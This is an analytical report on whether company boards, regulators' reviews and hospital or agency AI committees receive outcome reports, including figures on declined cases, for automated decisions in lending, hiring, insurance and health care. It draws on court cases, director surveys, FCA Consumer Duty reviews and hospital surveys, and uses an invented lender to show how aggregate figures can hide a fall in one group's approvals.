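# Whether boards and AI committees see the outcomes of automated decisions, including declined cases

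## Automated decisions, the bodies that oversee them, and three kinds of report

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or largely settles before a human signs it off. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, employers to choose whom to interview, health insurers to set how much care they will pay for, and public agencies to award benefits. In each of these organisations, some body is accountable for the system but doesn't run it. This may be the board of directors, a committee of the board, a committee of managers responsible for AI, or a public-sector equivalent. In this report, "governance body" means any of these.

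A governance body learns about an automated decision system largely from the reports it receives. Some reports cover how many cases the system handles and what it saves, and others cover whether staff followed the required steps. A third kind covers what happened to the people affected by the decisions. Directors can learn what became of declined cases only from this third kind. Declined cases are the people or requests that the system refused, screened out or ranked too low for anyone to consider.

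### What counts as an automated decision

The leading European case on the question is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A bank refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to repay, based on the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court in the case found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union then ruled that an agency that produces such a score is itself taking an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

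The same thing happens less visibly in hiring. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a typical arrangement. The ICO was the UK data protection regulator until the Information Commission took over its functions in September 2026. A recruiting manager receives each candidate's answers with a red, amber or green score, and is trained to review everyone. In practice, the manager reads the green candidates' answers and perhaps some of the amber ones, but only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

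That example is especially relevant to declined cases, because humans focus on the people who are doing well and leave the rest to the software. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers, concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions, although most of them believed their tools only supported a human decision. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding is a poor guide to how common the practice is across the economy.

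The best-known example in health insurance is nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that the companies used the tool to deny coverage in violation of patients' insurance agreements. Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care. Potter also reports that staff risked discipline if they missed an internal target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted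 length. If that is right, the prediction largely determined how long a patient's stay would be covered before any employee looked at the patient. The companies were still defending the case in September 2026.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making under UK data protection law, gives the example of a social security system that profiles claimants and works out whether each is entitled to a benefit and how much to pay. The result has a legal effect and can also determine whether someone can rent a home. The ICO excludes cases where a machine only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts.

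A lot therefore depends on how much a human must do before a decision stops counting as automated. Under the ICO's draft, a reviewer must understand the system, weigh the relevant facts, have the authority to change the result, and review each person's case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, applies its rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the corresponding test, as set out by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to depart from it. Both regulators look at what the reviewer actually does, so an organisation that lists a tool as "decision support" based on job descriptions may misclassify it, and its board will then be misinformed.

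### What boards and committees do

A board of directors sets a company's direction and appoints and supervises its senior managers, but does not run the business day to day. *The Board Monitoring Function*, a paper on AI and corporate governance, treats the board of a large public company as a monitoring body, usually constrained by limited time, limited information and its own make-up. Directors usually meet a handful of times a year and work from papers that managers have prepared. But leaders remain accountable for their organisation's decisions whether an algorithm or a team of people makes them, according to the *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the UK government's advisory body on data ethics.

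A board committee is a smaller group of directors to whom the board delegates a subject, such as audit or risk. It has time to read the papers more closely, question the managers responsible and ask for further analysis, and it reports back to the full board. Delegating a subject does not relieve the other directors of responsibility.

A management AI committee consists of employees, typically from legal, compliance, technology and business teams. It decides which systems may be used and on what conditions, monitors them afterwards, and chooses which problems to escalate. Its members are much closer to the data than directors are. If nobody on the committee asks for figures on declined cases, the board is unlikely to receive any.

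Draft guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, show one way to divide the work. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* describes a framework that the board and senior management establish and oversee, which includes identifying where the firm uses AI, assessing how much each use matters and keeping an inventory. Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) adds that the MAS expects a cross-functional committee to oversee the risks where the exposure is material. The framework should also cover escalation, incident reporting and periodic review. These headings do not specify whether the reports should cover the people whom a system turns away.

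### Usage, process and outcome reports

A usage report covers how much people use a system and what it saves, using measures such as volume, adoption, speed, cost and return on investment. It helps a board judge whether the system is heavily used and worth the money. *8 Questions Boards of Directors Must Ask to Evaluate an AI Strategy*, from the consultancy Gartner, lists revenue growth, margins and the effect on productivity among the items to track under strategy. Gartner also advises boards to ask about accuracy and bias.

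A process report records whether staff carried out the required steps, such as completing reviews, adopting policies and training employees. A board can use it to judge whether the organisation did what it committed to do. The indicators in EC-Council's *Board-Level Metrics for Measuring AI Accountability* include the share of AI projects that staff have mapped to governance controls and the number of exceptions, especially those that bypass a risk review.

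*Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, 2026) describes a weakness in process reports. A system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes, perhaps because a supplier updates the model or because staff begin to defer to its output. Erpenbach recommends checking periodically that the system still shapes the decision the organisation approved it for, at the same level of risk. This would catch a summarising tool that has turned into a screening tool, but not necessarily a screening tool that does its approved job and has begun to turn away the wrong people.

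An outcome report covers what happened to the people whom the system judged, including errors, harms and differences between groups. A board can use it to ask whether the decisions are good and for whom they go wrong. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) recommends that health systems monitor their AI on a fixed schedule, specify the measures that staff must report and set thresholds for action. It would also like results split by patient subgroup, though it concedes that no off-the-shelf tool yet does this continuously.

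Real board papers mix the three kinds of report, and they are easy to confuse. AB magazine's *AI buck stops with boards*, for instance, suggests that directors ask how many AI decisions the organisation makes each day, how many of them a human reviews, and what happens when there are more cases than reviewers can handle. These are sensible questions, but the first is about usage and the other two are about process, so a board could get full answers without learning anything about the people who were declined. The same data can also move from one kind of report to another. A lender's total approvals measure volume, but they become information about outcomes once an analyst splits them by group.

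### Why exclusion tends to be silent

A former head of complaints units at several large financial companies argues in Corporate Board Member's *AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue* that failures often show first in small operating signals, such as an unusual pattern of complaints. Directors might reasonably expect to hear about it if a system were treating people badly, but the complaints signal depends on those people complaining.

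In TetraLogical's *Is your board getting AI accessibility governance right?* (1 December 2026), the accessibility specialist Léonie Watson warns boards that exclusion "is often silent until it's too late". A customer who cannot get past a chatbot goes to another company. If a biased screening tool rejects a candidate, the employer never interviews them and does not find out what it lost. Watson considers "we haven't had any complaints" a weak answer for an executive to give a board, since it shows only that nobody complained. She offers no measurements, and her firm sells accessibility services, but her reasoning is sound and applies well beyond disability.

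The silence has other causes too. A person who is refused sees only their own case, and only the organisation can examine the whole pool of applicants to find out whether the system refuses people like them more often than others. Many people do not know that software was involved, and the ICO told employers to inform candidates better about this. Those who do ask may not learn why they were refused. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and the CJEU observed that a bank in such a case generally does not have that information.

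Unlike applicants for loans or jobs, people who are refused benefits usually have no other agency to apply to. Some will protest more for that reason, but others will give up or assume that the refusal was correct, and the last two groups look the same to the agency.

### One lender, two quarters

An invented lender that uses a scoring system to decide on personal loans illustrates the difference between the reports. In each of two quarters, it receives 10,000 completed applications, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, and approves 6,000. The groups could be two ethnic groups, or A could be applicants without a disability and B applicants with one. The approval rate is the share of people in a stated pool whom the lender accepts.

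| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Approval rate, all applicants | 60% | 60% |
| Group A: approved out of 9,000 | 5,400 (60%) | 5,600 (62%) |
| Group B: approved out of 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |

A usage report would contain the first three rows, which are identical in both quarters. If the speed and cost of each decision also hold steady, directors who read only this report will conclude that nothing has changed. A process report may not help either. If staff completed every scheduled review in both quarters, it would be the same each time, even if a supplier had updated the scoring model in between.

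The lender will also track its losses. Of the 6,000 people it approved in the second quarter, 300 (5%) default. This default rate measures outcomes, but only for accepted applicants, because the 4,000 people the lender declined had no loan from it to repay.

The quarters differ in the last two rows of the table. Group B's approval rate fell from 60% to 40%, and the number of its members whom the lender declined rose from 400 to 600. The total doesn't show this change because group A gained 200 approvals while group B lost 200. Those 200 are a fifth of group B's applicants but only about 2% of group A's, since group A is nine times as large. Analysts often express such a gap as an impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group.

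The figures do not establish systematic exclusion, a repeated pattern in which a system rejects members of a group for reasons unrelated to their eligibility or merit. This is a single quarter, and group B's applicants may have had lower incomes or heavier debts than those of the quarter before, or the scoring model may have changed in a way that counts against them. A director who has the group figures can ask the managers which happened. Complaints might not prompt that question, because the lender declined 4,000 people in each quarter and the number of complaints could easily have stayed the same.

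## What company boards receive: director surveys and regulators' reading of board papers

Surveys of directors cannot show how many boards receive group figures like the lender's, because their questions are mostly about whether AI is on the agenda and who oversees it. The UK's financial regulator has better evidence, because it has asked firms for the papers their boards and committees received, read them, and published its findings. Its reviews cover the treatment of customers in general, however, and it is unknown how much of them concerns automated decisions.

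### What directors report about AI metrics

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body for board members, surveyed public and private companies separately in 2025. Both surveys listed 13 activities relating to AI oversight and asked respondents to tick all those their board had performed. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), nine of the 146 respondents (6.16%) ticked "Established metrics for management reporting". In the *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), ten of the 65 respondents (15.38%) did.

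| Activity the board has performed | Public companies (146 respondents) | Private companies (65 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49.3% | 43.1% |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36.3% | 24.6% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 22.6% | 16.9% |
| Established metrics for management reporting | 6.2% | 15.4% |

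Ten times as many public-company respondents said their board had made time to discuss AI as said it had decided which figures managers should report. In each survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents said the board had audited where the company uses AI. Without such an audit, directors may not know which systems make decisions about people, let alone whom those systems turn away.

The apparent lead of private companies is based on very few respondents. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 11% for public companies and from 9% to 26% for private ones. NACD collected the answers from directors and others who serve boards, so two respondents could also be describing the same board. The wording also doesn't specify what the metrics measure, so a director could truthfully tick the box whether the board had asked for a quarterly figure on AI spending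 or for refusals by ethnic group.

More directors prioritized expertise and agenda time than information. When NACD asked 84 private-company respondents for the most critical factor in effective board oversight of AI, 27% chose directors' education and expertise, 25% a management team with the right expertise, 20% time on the agenda, and 17% "appropriate information and metrics". A year later, NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) reported that directors wanted more effective risk reporting, with more insight into emerging trends. NACD connects that wish to the company's resilience, not to its treatment of the people it makes decisions about.

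### How ten respondents became "15 percent of boards"

McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* (Baig, Dave and colleagues, December 2025) states that "only about 15 percent of boards currently receive AI-related metrics". McKinsey interviewed directors from 75 boards for the article, but the figure matches the 15.38% in NACD's private-company survey and probably comes from there.

If it does, the claim does not follow, because NACD asked whether the board had established metrics, whereas McKinsey's sentence is about what a board receives. Managers often choose the figures in board papers, so a board can receive AI metrics every quarter without having established any. A board can also ask for figures that managers do not yet have the data to produce. The share of boards that receive some AI figures may well be higher than 15%, since a single slide on adoption or spending would count.

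McKinsey also generalises from ten private-company respondents to all boards. NACD's public-company survey had more than twice as many respondents and put the figure at 6%. Combining the two surveys gives 19 of 211 respondents, or 9%. None of these percentages measures how many boards see outcomes, because NACD did not ask what the metrics covered.

### How often boards discuss AI, and what consultants tell them to track

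*The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a larger survey by the consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects, an online network for directors, measured how often boards discuss AI. In the last quarter of 2025, 772 board members and senior executives around the world were asked, "To what extent is the board integrating AI into its oversight agenda?" Of these, 26% said AI was a regular topic at every meeting, 32% that the board mainly reserved it for strategy discussions, 19% that it came up only if management raised it, 9% that the board discussed it twice a year, and 13% that the board rarely discussed it.

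Protiviti presents the 26% as a share of directors, but 36% of the respondents were only executives, describing boards they do not sit on. Protiviti notes that some respondents may also have considered only the full board and not its committees. The share was higher in financial services, at 33%, and highest where respondents perceived a high return on AI investment, at 63%, compared with 13% where they perceived a low return. Protiviti takes this as a sign that engaged boards get better results, but directors may equally talk more about AI once it starts to make money.

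A board can discuss AI at every meeting without ever seeing an outcome report. Protiviti did not ask whether directors learn what happens to the people AI systems make decisions about, including those who are declined, and neither did NACD in the questions described above.

Both consultancies also recommend metrics to boards, and their lists are evidence of what a board is likely to get if it follows mainstream advice. McKinsey names a handful of measures. Protiviti lists 30 "metrics and indicators", many of them about the board's own habits, such as how often AI appears on the agenda. The table classifies the main ones.

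| Recommended metric | Source | Kind of report |
|---|---|---|
| Return on investment, by business unit or against the business case | McKinsey, Protiviti | Usage |
| Share of processes that use AI, or of AI projects running at scale | McKinsey, Protiviti | Usage |
| Progress in retraining staff | McKinsey | Process |
| Results of backup drills; alignment with regulation | McKinsey | Process |
| Share of major AI projects with a documented risk review | Protiviti | Process |
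| Existence and maturity of an ethical AI framework | Protiviti | Process |
| Override rate: how often people reverse the system's output | McKinsey | Process, with some information about outcomes |
| Frequency and severity of AI risk issues escalated to the board | Protiviti | Outcome, but only for problems that somebody noticed |
| Management's confidence in responsible deployment | Protiviti | None of these: it records an opinion |

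Only the override rate and the escalated issues come close to measuring outcomes, and both tend to miss errors in declined cases. A rising override rate may mean that a system is making more mistakes. But people can override only the decisions they review, and the recruiting manager in the ICO's example barely looked at the candidates with red scores. The override rate for those candidates would be close to zero however many of them the tool had scored wrongly. Similarly, a wrong refusal is escalated only if someone inside the company finds out that it was wrong.

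McKinsey's article is mainly about competition and investment, and its metrics suit that purpose. Protiviti suggests that boards ask whether the company's documented values "consider bias, discrimination" and other risks, but a board could get a yes from someone who had only read the policy. Protiviti also urges directors to challenge management on "how outcomes are measured". The metrics it lists with this advice are deployment, return on investment and management's confidence, so it means outcomes for the company.

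### The Consumer Duty's monitoring rule and board report

UK financial firms have to report on a different kind of outcome. The Consumer Duty requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It took effect on 31 July 2023 for products on sale, and a year later for closed products, which firms no longer sell but some customers still hold. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, wrote the Duty's rules and supervises compliance.

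The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires a firm to regularly monitor the outcomes customers receive from its products, communications and customer support. The monitoring must let the firm tell whether its products meet buyers' needs and offer fair value, and whether customers get the information and support they need. The firm must also be able to identify whether it has caused anyone harm, and whether any group of customers is experiencing different outcomes from another group of customers of the same product. If one group does worse, the firm must take appropriate action.

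The words "of the same product" could exclude some declined cases. The comparison covers a policyholder whose insurer rejects a claim, because they already have the product, but a lender could read the rule as leaving out people it refused a loan, because they never got one. If the invented lender took that view in its second quarter, it would compare its 5,600 borrowers from group A with its 400 from group B. It might find that both groups default at the same rate, complain equally rarely and are equally happy with the service. Its report would be accurate but would omit the fall in group B's approvals from 600 to 400.

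The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* gives some support to a broader reading. The FCA suggests that firms review whether certain groups are more likely to buy certain products, and asks whether firms analyse outcomes in as much detail as they do when they target sales. In its advice on customer support, it lists "declined/successful claims analysis" among the types of data firms could use, along with abandoned claims and unusually low volumes of claims. This is one of eleven optional suggestions, and it concerns insurance claims rather than applications.

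The FCA's guidance also tells firms to develop information that goes beyond complaints, since some badly treated customers do not complain. It cites January 2022 research by the Institute of Customer Service, which found that 18.6% of bank and building society customers who had experienced a problem with an organisation did not report it. In insurance, the figure was 17.5%. Unlike these customers, an applicant refused by a faulty model may not know that anything has gone wrong.

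Firms do not have to collect data on protected characteristics such as ethnicity to comply with the monitoring rule, so a lender can meet it without knowing the ethnicity of anyone it refuses. If firms already hold such data, the FCA expects them to use it where possible, and it says that names and postcodes can sometimes be used as proxies for ethnicity.

At least once a year, the board or its equivalent must review and approve a report on the results of the monitoring. In doing so, it must confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm is complying with the Duty, agree any action needed and assess whether the firm's future strategy is consistent with the Duty. Under the guidance, the assessment should cover any evidence of poor outcomes, including whether one group of customers is doing worse than another, and evaluate the cause. The FCA can ask for the report and the management information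 behind it, meaning the figures managers use to monitor the business.

### What the FCA found in the papers

The FCA has published four sets of findings about this monitoring. In December 2023 it asked 20 larger insurance firms, including intermediaries and outsourcing companies, for their latest board or committee reporting. It published the results on 26 June 2024, about a month before insurers had to complete their first annual reports, as Insurance Post's *FCA demands insurers up their Consumer Duty monitoring game* noted. For *Consumer Duty board reports* (December 2024), the FCA read the first annual reports of 180 firms from across financial services, 55 of them small, and asked for the supporting papers and minutes.

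The findings on second-year reports, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) dates to 16 April 2026, come from *Year 2 Consumer Duty Board Reports* by Pearson, the FCA's head of consumer policy. Pearson does not give the number of reports. The most recent review, the FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), is dated 27 July 2026 and draws on board reports, firms' answers to information requests and a survey of 56 firms.

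#### Completed steps in place of results

Directors often learned from the insurers' papers whether staff had done their reviews, but little about what the reviews had found. The reporting often covered little more than the number and timeliness of product reviews and, on price, of value assessments, which check whether a product is worth what customers pay for it. The FCA pointed out that a low number of outstanding assessments does not show whether customers are getting fair value. It concluded that most of the 20 firms needed information about outcomes rather than process in all four areas the Duty covers.

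Other insurers gave their boards plenty of data but no explanation, and no recommendations even where the figures showed poor outcomes. The FCA acknowledged that board papers were unlikely to contain all the data a firm held. Its criticism is therefore about what reached directors, and staff below board level at some of these firms may have known much more.

Some firms in the FCA's July 2026 review made the same substitution, using "conversion rates or review completion" as a proxy for customer outcomes. A conversion rate is the share of potential customers who end up buying. It falls when a lender declines more applicants, but it doesn't separate them from people who changed their minds. It also would not have shown the change at the invented lender, whose total approvals stayed the same.

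One of the FCA's examples of good practice shows how hard this problem is to avoid. A firm learned that customers wanted a more direct way to raise queries, so it added a chat function to its app and then used AI to route people to the right team. Over six months, the average time to a first response fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and the average time to a resolution fell from four days to under three hours. Customers presumably benefited. But these averages cover only queries that received a response or a resolution, so they do not show how many people could not get past the chatbot and gave up, which is the kind of exclusion Watson warned boards about.

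Better practice starts with defining a good outcome. One firm in the July review did this for each of its main products and at each stage, such as joining, using the service and leaving, so it could check each stage separately. In the first-year reports, by contrast, the FCA found broad assertions that products met the needs of their target market, and thresholds for which the firm gave no good reason. A red, amber or green rating is of little use to directors who do not know why its thresholds were chosen.

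Even boards that receive outcome figures can be misled by the accompanying text. One first-year report detailed what the firm was doing for vulnerable customers, but its own data indicated that fewer than half of them were getting good outcomes. The Financial Ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, kept finding against another firm at a high rate, but the conclusions of that firm's report did not reflect this.

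#### Differences between groups of customers

In the papers the FCA read, the insurers did not consistently follow the rule on comparing groups of customers. A few did compare them, for example by age, residency status or how long they had been customers. Where they did, the FCA saw evidence of different outcomes, which led to further analysis or action. The FCA does not say how many firms these were, and firms may look first where they already suspect a problem. Still, this suggests that the lack of reported differences in the other insurers' papers is poor evidence that their customers all fared equally well.

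The first annual reports dealt mainly with vulnerable customers, meaning people at greater risk of harm because of their health, finances or life events. Some firms put all vulnerable customers in a single category. By the second year, Pearson saw more comparisons across customer groups and better segmentation of vulnerable customers, though the quality and depth of analysis still varied.

In July 2026 the FCA again found limited evidence of how outcomes differ between groups. One firm used a single figure for customers with health problems, low financial resilience or recent life events because it had too few in each group to analyse separately. Percentages for small groups do vary widely by chance, but a combined figure can hide a decline in one group, as the invented lender's overall approval rate did.

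#### People whom firms turned away

The reviews contain very little about declined cases. The insurer review has no finding on rejected claims. Its closest reference is to earlier FCA work on life insurance, given as an example of the harm that can result if a firm does not monitor what happens to terminally ill customers who try to claim. Sperrin, in *Consumer Duty*, an analysis for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, mentions a separate FCA review of claims handling, which found that some insurers had limited control over the outside companies handling their claims, and that firms promoted cash settlements without checking the outcomes.

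The review of 180 first-year reports does not discuss declined customers either, but it describes smaller firms that used cheap website analytics to see where people abandoned an application. One firm found that many left at the pages about fees, so it simplified the language and layout, and more people finished. These people had chosen to leave rather than been refused, but the example shows small firms collecting useful evidence about people who had not become customers.

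Only one example in the July 2026 review concerns rejected applicants. A firm that sold high-risk products analysed its data on rejected applicants to check whether its marketing was reaching the right people. It found that some channels were sending it many applicants without enough income or savings, and ended two arrangements with affiliates, which are outside parties paid to send customers to a firm. The FCA commended this as a proactive way to reduce the risk of customers being offered unsuitable products. Sperrin praises the firm for documenting every step.

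The firm assumed its refusals were correct and asked why so many unsuitable people had applied. That is reasonable for a high-risk product, where accepting someone who cannot afford the losses may do more harm than turning away someone who could. With a loan, a job or medical cover, a wrongful refusal can seriously harm the person refused. The firm could have used the same records to check whether it had rejected anyone who met its criteria, or rejected some groups more often than others, but nothing in the example indicates that it did or that the FCA expected it to.

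Another firm reported figures that bear on refusals, though it did not present them that way. Its complaints data showed that some customers faced delays because they had to post identity documents before they could withdraw money. The firm changed its verification method and reported to a committee and the board that pass rates had improved by 5% for anti-money-laundering checks and 20% for bank verification. The board therefore learned that the checks were stopping a smaller share of people, but it would still need to know how many of those who continued to fail were genuine customers, and who they were.

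#### What boards did with the papers

Boards can ask for more when a report is thin, and in the first year the FCA saw some request further information on target markets and on how a firm had tested its communications with users. At one firm, a board member did not believe that current plans would solve the problems facing vulnerable customers and pressed for a clear plan, which became a senior manager's responsibility. Another firm kept a tracker of everything the board had asked for during the year.

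At other firms, the minutes did not always show effective challenge to the reports. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA findings following review into firms approaches to completing the first annual* (2024) lists this among the FCA's main areas for improvement. In the second year, according to Pearson, most boards reviewed and approved the reports, but many did not adequately document what they had questioned. The July 2026 review found that in many cases boards concentrated on reviewing and approving reports instead of challenging them or pushing for further action. Minutes are often brief, so some directors may have asked harder questions than were recorded. But a board that only approves what it is given is unlikely to see declined cases, because someone first has to notice that they are missing.

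#### How far the findings extend

The FCA's evidence is stronger than the surveys because its staff read what directors had received, but it does not show how common the weaknesses are. The FCA writes of "some" and "many" firms without counting them, it selected the 180 firms for a targeted review, and the four exercises used different samples and methods. The second-year improvement that Pearson describes is therefore hard to measure, especially as several of the same weaknesses appear in the July review three months later.

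The reviews also do not separate decisions made by software from those made by people. The July review mostly mentions AI as a tool that helps firms, for instance by routing customers or checking whether a letter is confusing. A firm could monitor its call centre very well without monitoring its credit model at all, and the FCA's findings would not show the difference.

The Consumer Duty requires all the firms to monitor outcomes, compare groups and report to the board, and the firms knew that the regulator could ask for the results. Boards of companies that face no such requirement probably receive less information. A technology company that screens job applicants, for example, does not have to write a Consumer Duty report about them.

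The FCA has proposed ending the requirement for a standalone Consumer Duty board report, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026). Firms would be able to include the material in their existing board reporting, as long as it reaches the board at least annually and allows for effective challenge, according to the law firm TLT's *Consumer Duty* (2026). The proposal is part of the FCA's *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), a consultation that ran from 29 June to 18 September 2026 and also proposed narrowing the Duty's scope and applying it more proportionately.

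Directors may pay more attention to customer outcomes that appear alongside the figures they use to run the business. The outcomes could also be reduced to a few lines in a longer pack, where neither the board nor the FCA can easily see what is missing. TLT adds that firms should generally focus on trends across a product's target market rather than on individual customers' data. That would save firms work but could leave them with less data for comparing groups. The FCA expects to make any new rules in the first quarter of 2027.

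## What AI committees in hospitals and public agencies receive

A management AI committee is better placed than a board to see an automated system's results. In hospitals and public agencies, whether the committee sees them depends mostly on what information it receives after approving the system.

### How a committee reviews a system

A team that wants to introduce a system typically sends the committee documents about it. The committee may score the proposal against set thresholds, ask for changes, and then approve it, reject it or attach conditions. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) is one of the few detailed accounts of such committees at work. It draws on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science, held between July and September 2023. Eight of them described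 a review board at their organisation: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

Of the eight boards, both finance boards and two of the health boards reviewed every algorithm. One technology board and one health board reviewed only documentation, and another health board looked at a system only when its developers asked. One board met quarterly and others monthly, while several had no fixed meetings and considered systems as they came up for release. Three boards could only advise.

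Hadley and colleagues also asked how each board measured its own success. For four boards, interviewees named no measure or said the board had not yet chosen one. A health board counted its approvals and the problems it caught before deployment. Another counted registered tools, completed reviews and their results. One finance board tracked overdue findings, and the other judged itself by the lack of public failures.

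Most of these are process measures. The lack of public failures concerns outcomes, but it has the same weakness as a lack of complaints. The researchers recruited some of the interviewees at a conference on algorithmic fairness, so the interviewees were probably more interested in responsible AI than most of their peers, and boards elsewhere may well measure less.

The invented lender shows why the timing of a review matters. An AI committee that reviewed the scoring system in the first quarter, when both groups had the same approval rate, would have had good reason to let it continue. The committee would learn that group B's approval rate fell in the next quarter only if someone was required to send it new figures or a change to the model triggered another review.

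### How many hospitals check their models

Hospital models rarely refuse patients outright, but they still produce declined cases. Many hospitals use a model to identify the outpatients at highest risk so that staff can offer them follow-up care. If the model wrongly ranks a patient as low-risk, the patient may never get that offer and won't receive a refusal they could appeal.

The best national evidence comes from an American Hospital Association (AHA) survey of US hospitals' information technology. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 responses in a *Health Affairs* study published in January 2025. The study covered 2,425 acute-care hospitals, according to McDill (2025) in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, and 65% of them used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used these models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system,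 and 44% had tested them for bias in the same way.

A hospital needs both checks because overall accuracy can hide errors in a small group, just as the lender's overall approval rate hid group B's decline.

Most hospitals do not build the models they use. Among hospitals that used models, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they developed their own, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. The hospitals with the most reason to check a model are therefore often the least able to do so. Nong told McDill that poorer and rural hospitals buy products "off the shelf" that developers may have designed for very different patients.

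*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the 2024 survey and includes a figure for how many hospitals monitored their predictive models after launch. The figure counts only hospitals that checked most or all of those models.

| Check on predictive models, using the hospital's own data | Share of hospitals that use such models, 2024 |
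|---|---|
| Evaluated most or all for accuracy | 66% |
| Evaluated most or all for bias | 53% |
| Monitored most or all after deployment | 53% |
| Did all three | 47% |
| Did none of the three | 33% |

The shares for accuracy and bias are higher than in 2023, but the two studies may have defined users and evaluation differently. The hospitals in the last row may still have checked a few of their models. About half of the hospitals the AHA approached did not respond. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences such as size and ownership, but hospitals that neglect their models may have been less willing to respond. One person answered for each hospital, usually about their own area of work.

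The survey also cannot show how many hospitals compare groups of patients after launching a model. In its *2026 Information Technology Survey*, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks what share of models have had "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact". A hospital that tracks only the overall accuracy of each model can truthfully answer "all models". The AHA also asks who is accountable for evaluating AI, and lists an AI committee or task force as an option, but it does not ask who receives the results.

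US hospitals have adopted AI quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share with generative AI built into their health records rose from about 32% to 61% in a year. Hospitals mostly used generative AI to write up consultations, but 30% of hospitals used AI to generate prior authorisations, the requests that ask an insurer to approve treatment in advance. The analysis covers adoption and suppliers, not evaluation, so it is unclear whether checks have kept pace.

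### What comes back after a hospital approves a tool

People who work in hospital AI describe a strong review before launch and much less afterwards. According to DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), nearly every health system now has an intake committee and a validation study before launch, but it is far less clear who checks a tool eighteen months later. New products go to the committee, but an AI feature that a supplier switches on inside existing business software may avoid even this first review. Susannah Rose, who works on AI governance at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, says in DiMe's *Beyond Deployment* that most US health systems lack the staff, expertise and infrastructure to monitor AI actively once it is live.

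These are practitioners' impressions, and they are slightly at odds with a survey in which 53% of hospitals say they monitor most or all of their models. This may be partly because "monitoring" can mean anything from a yearly look at overall accuracy to a continuous check. The research literature supports the practitioners' more pessimistic view. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of published studies, found little direct evidence on monitoring in live use, and the strongest came from a handful of studies in rich countries, many of them in radiology.

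Even careful monitoring can miss the quality of a tool's output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The trial followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 consultations and measured their documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A committee could learn from these results that the tool saved effort, as it could from a usage report.

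Duke University's health system has a more complete arrangement, which *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes. Clinicians there use a platform called Scout to search and summarise patients' records, and they can save instructions as reusable tasks. The checks become stricter as more people use a task:

- A clinician who uses a task personally must review the output every time.
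- Before a limited launch to between 6 and 20 users, the task's owners must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety, and submit the results to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.
- Once a task is open to all eligible users, automated checks continue to test its facts and its consistency across cases, a language model audits its output, and staff report major findings to the governance body.

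Many committees lack the third stage, which requires someone to report back when results are bad. The stage is also new. Only two tasks had completed approval for the whole health system, and nobody had independently validated the thresholds. The checks test the quality of a summary, not whether a model overlooks one group of patients more than another.

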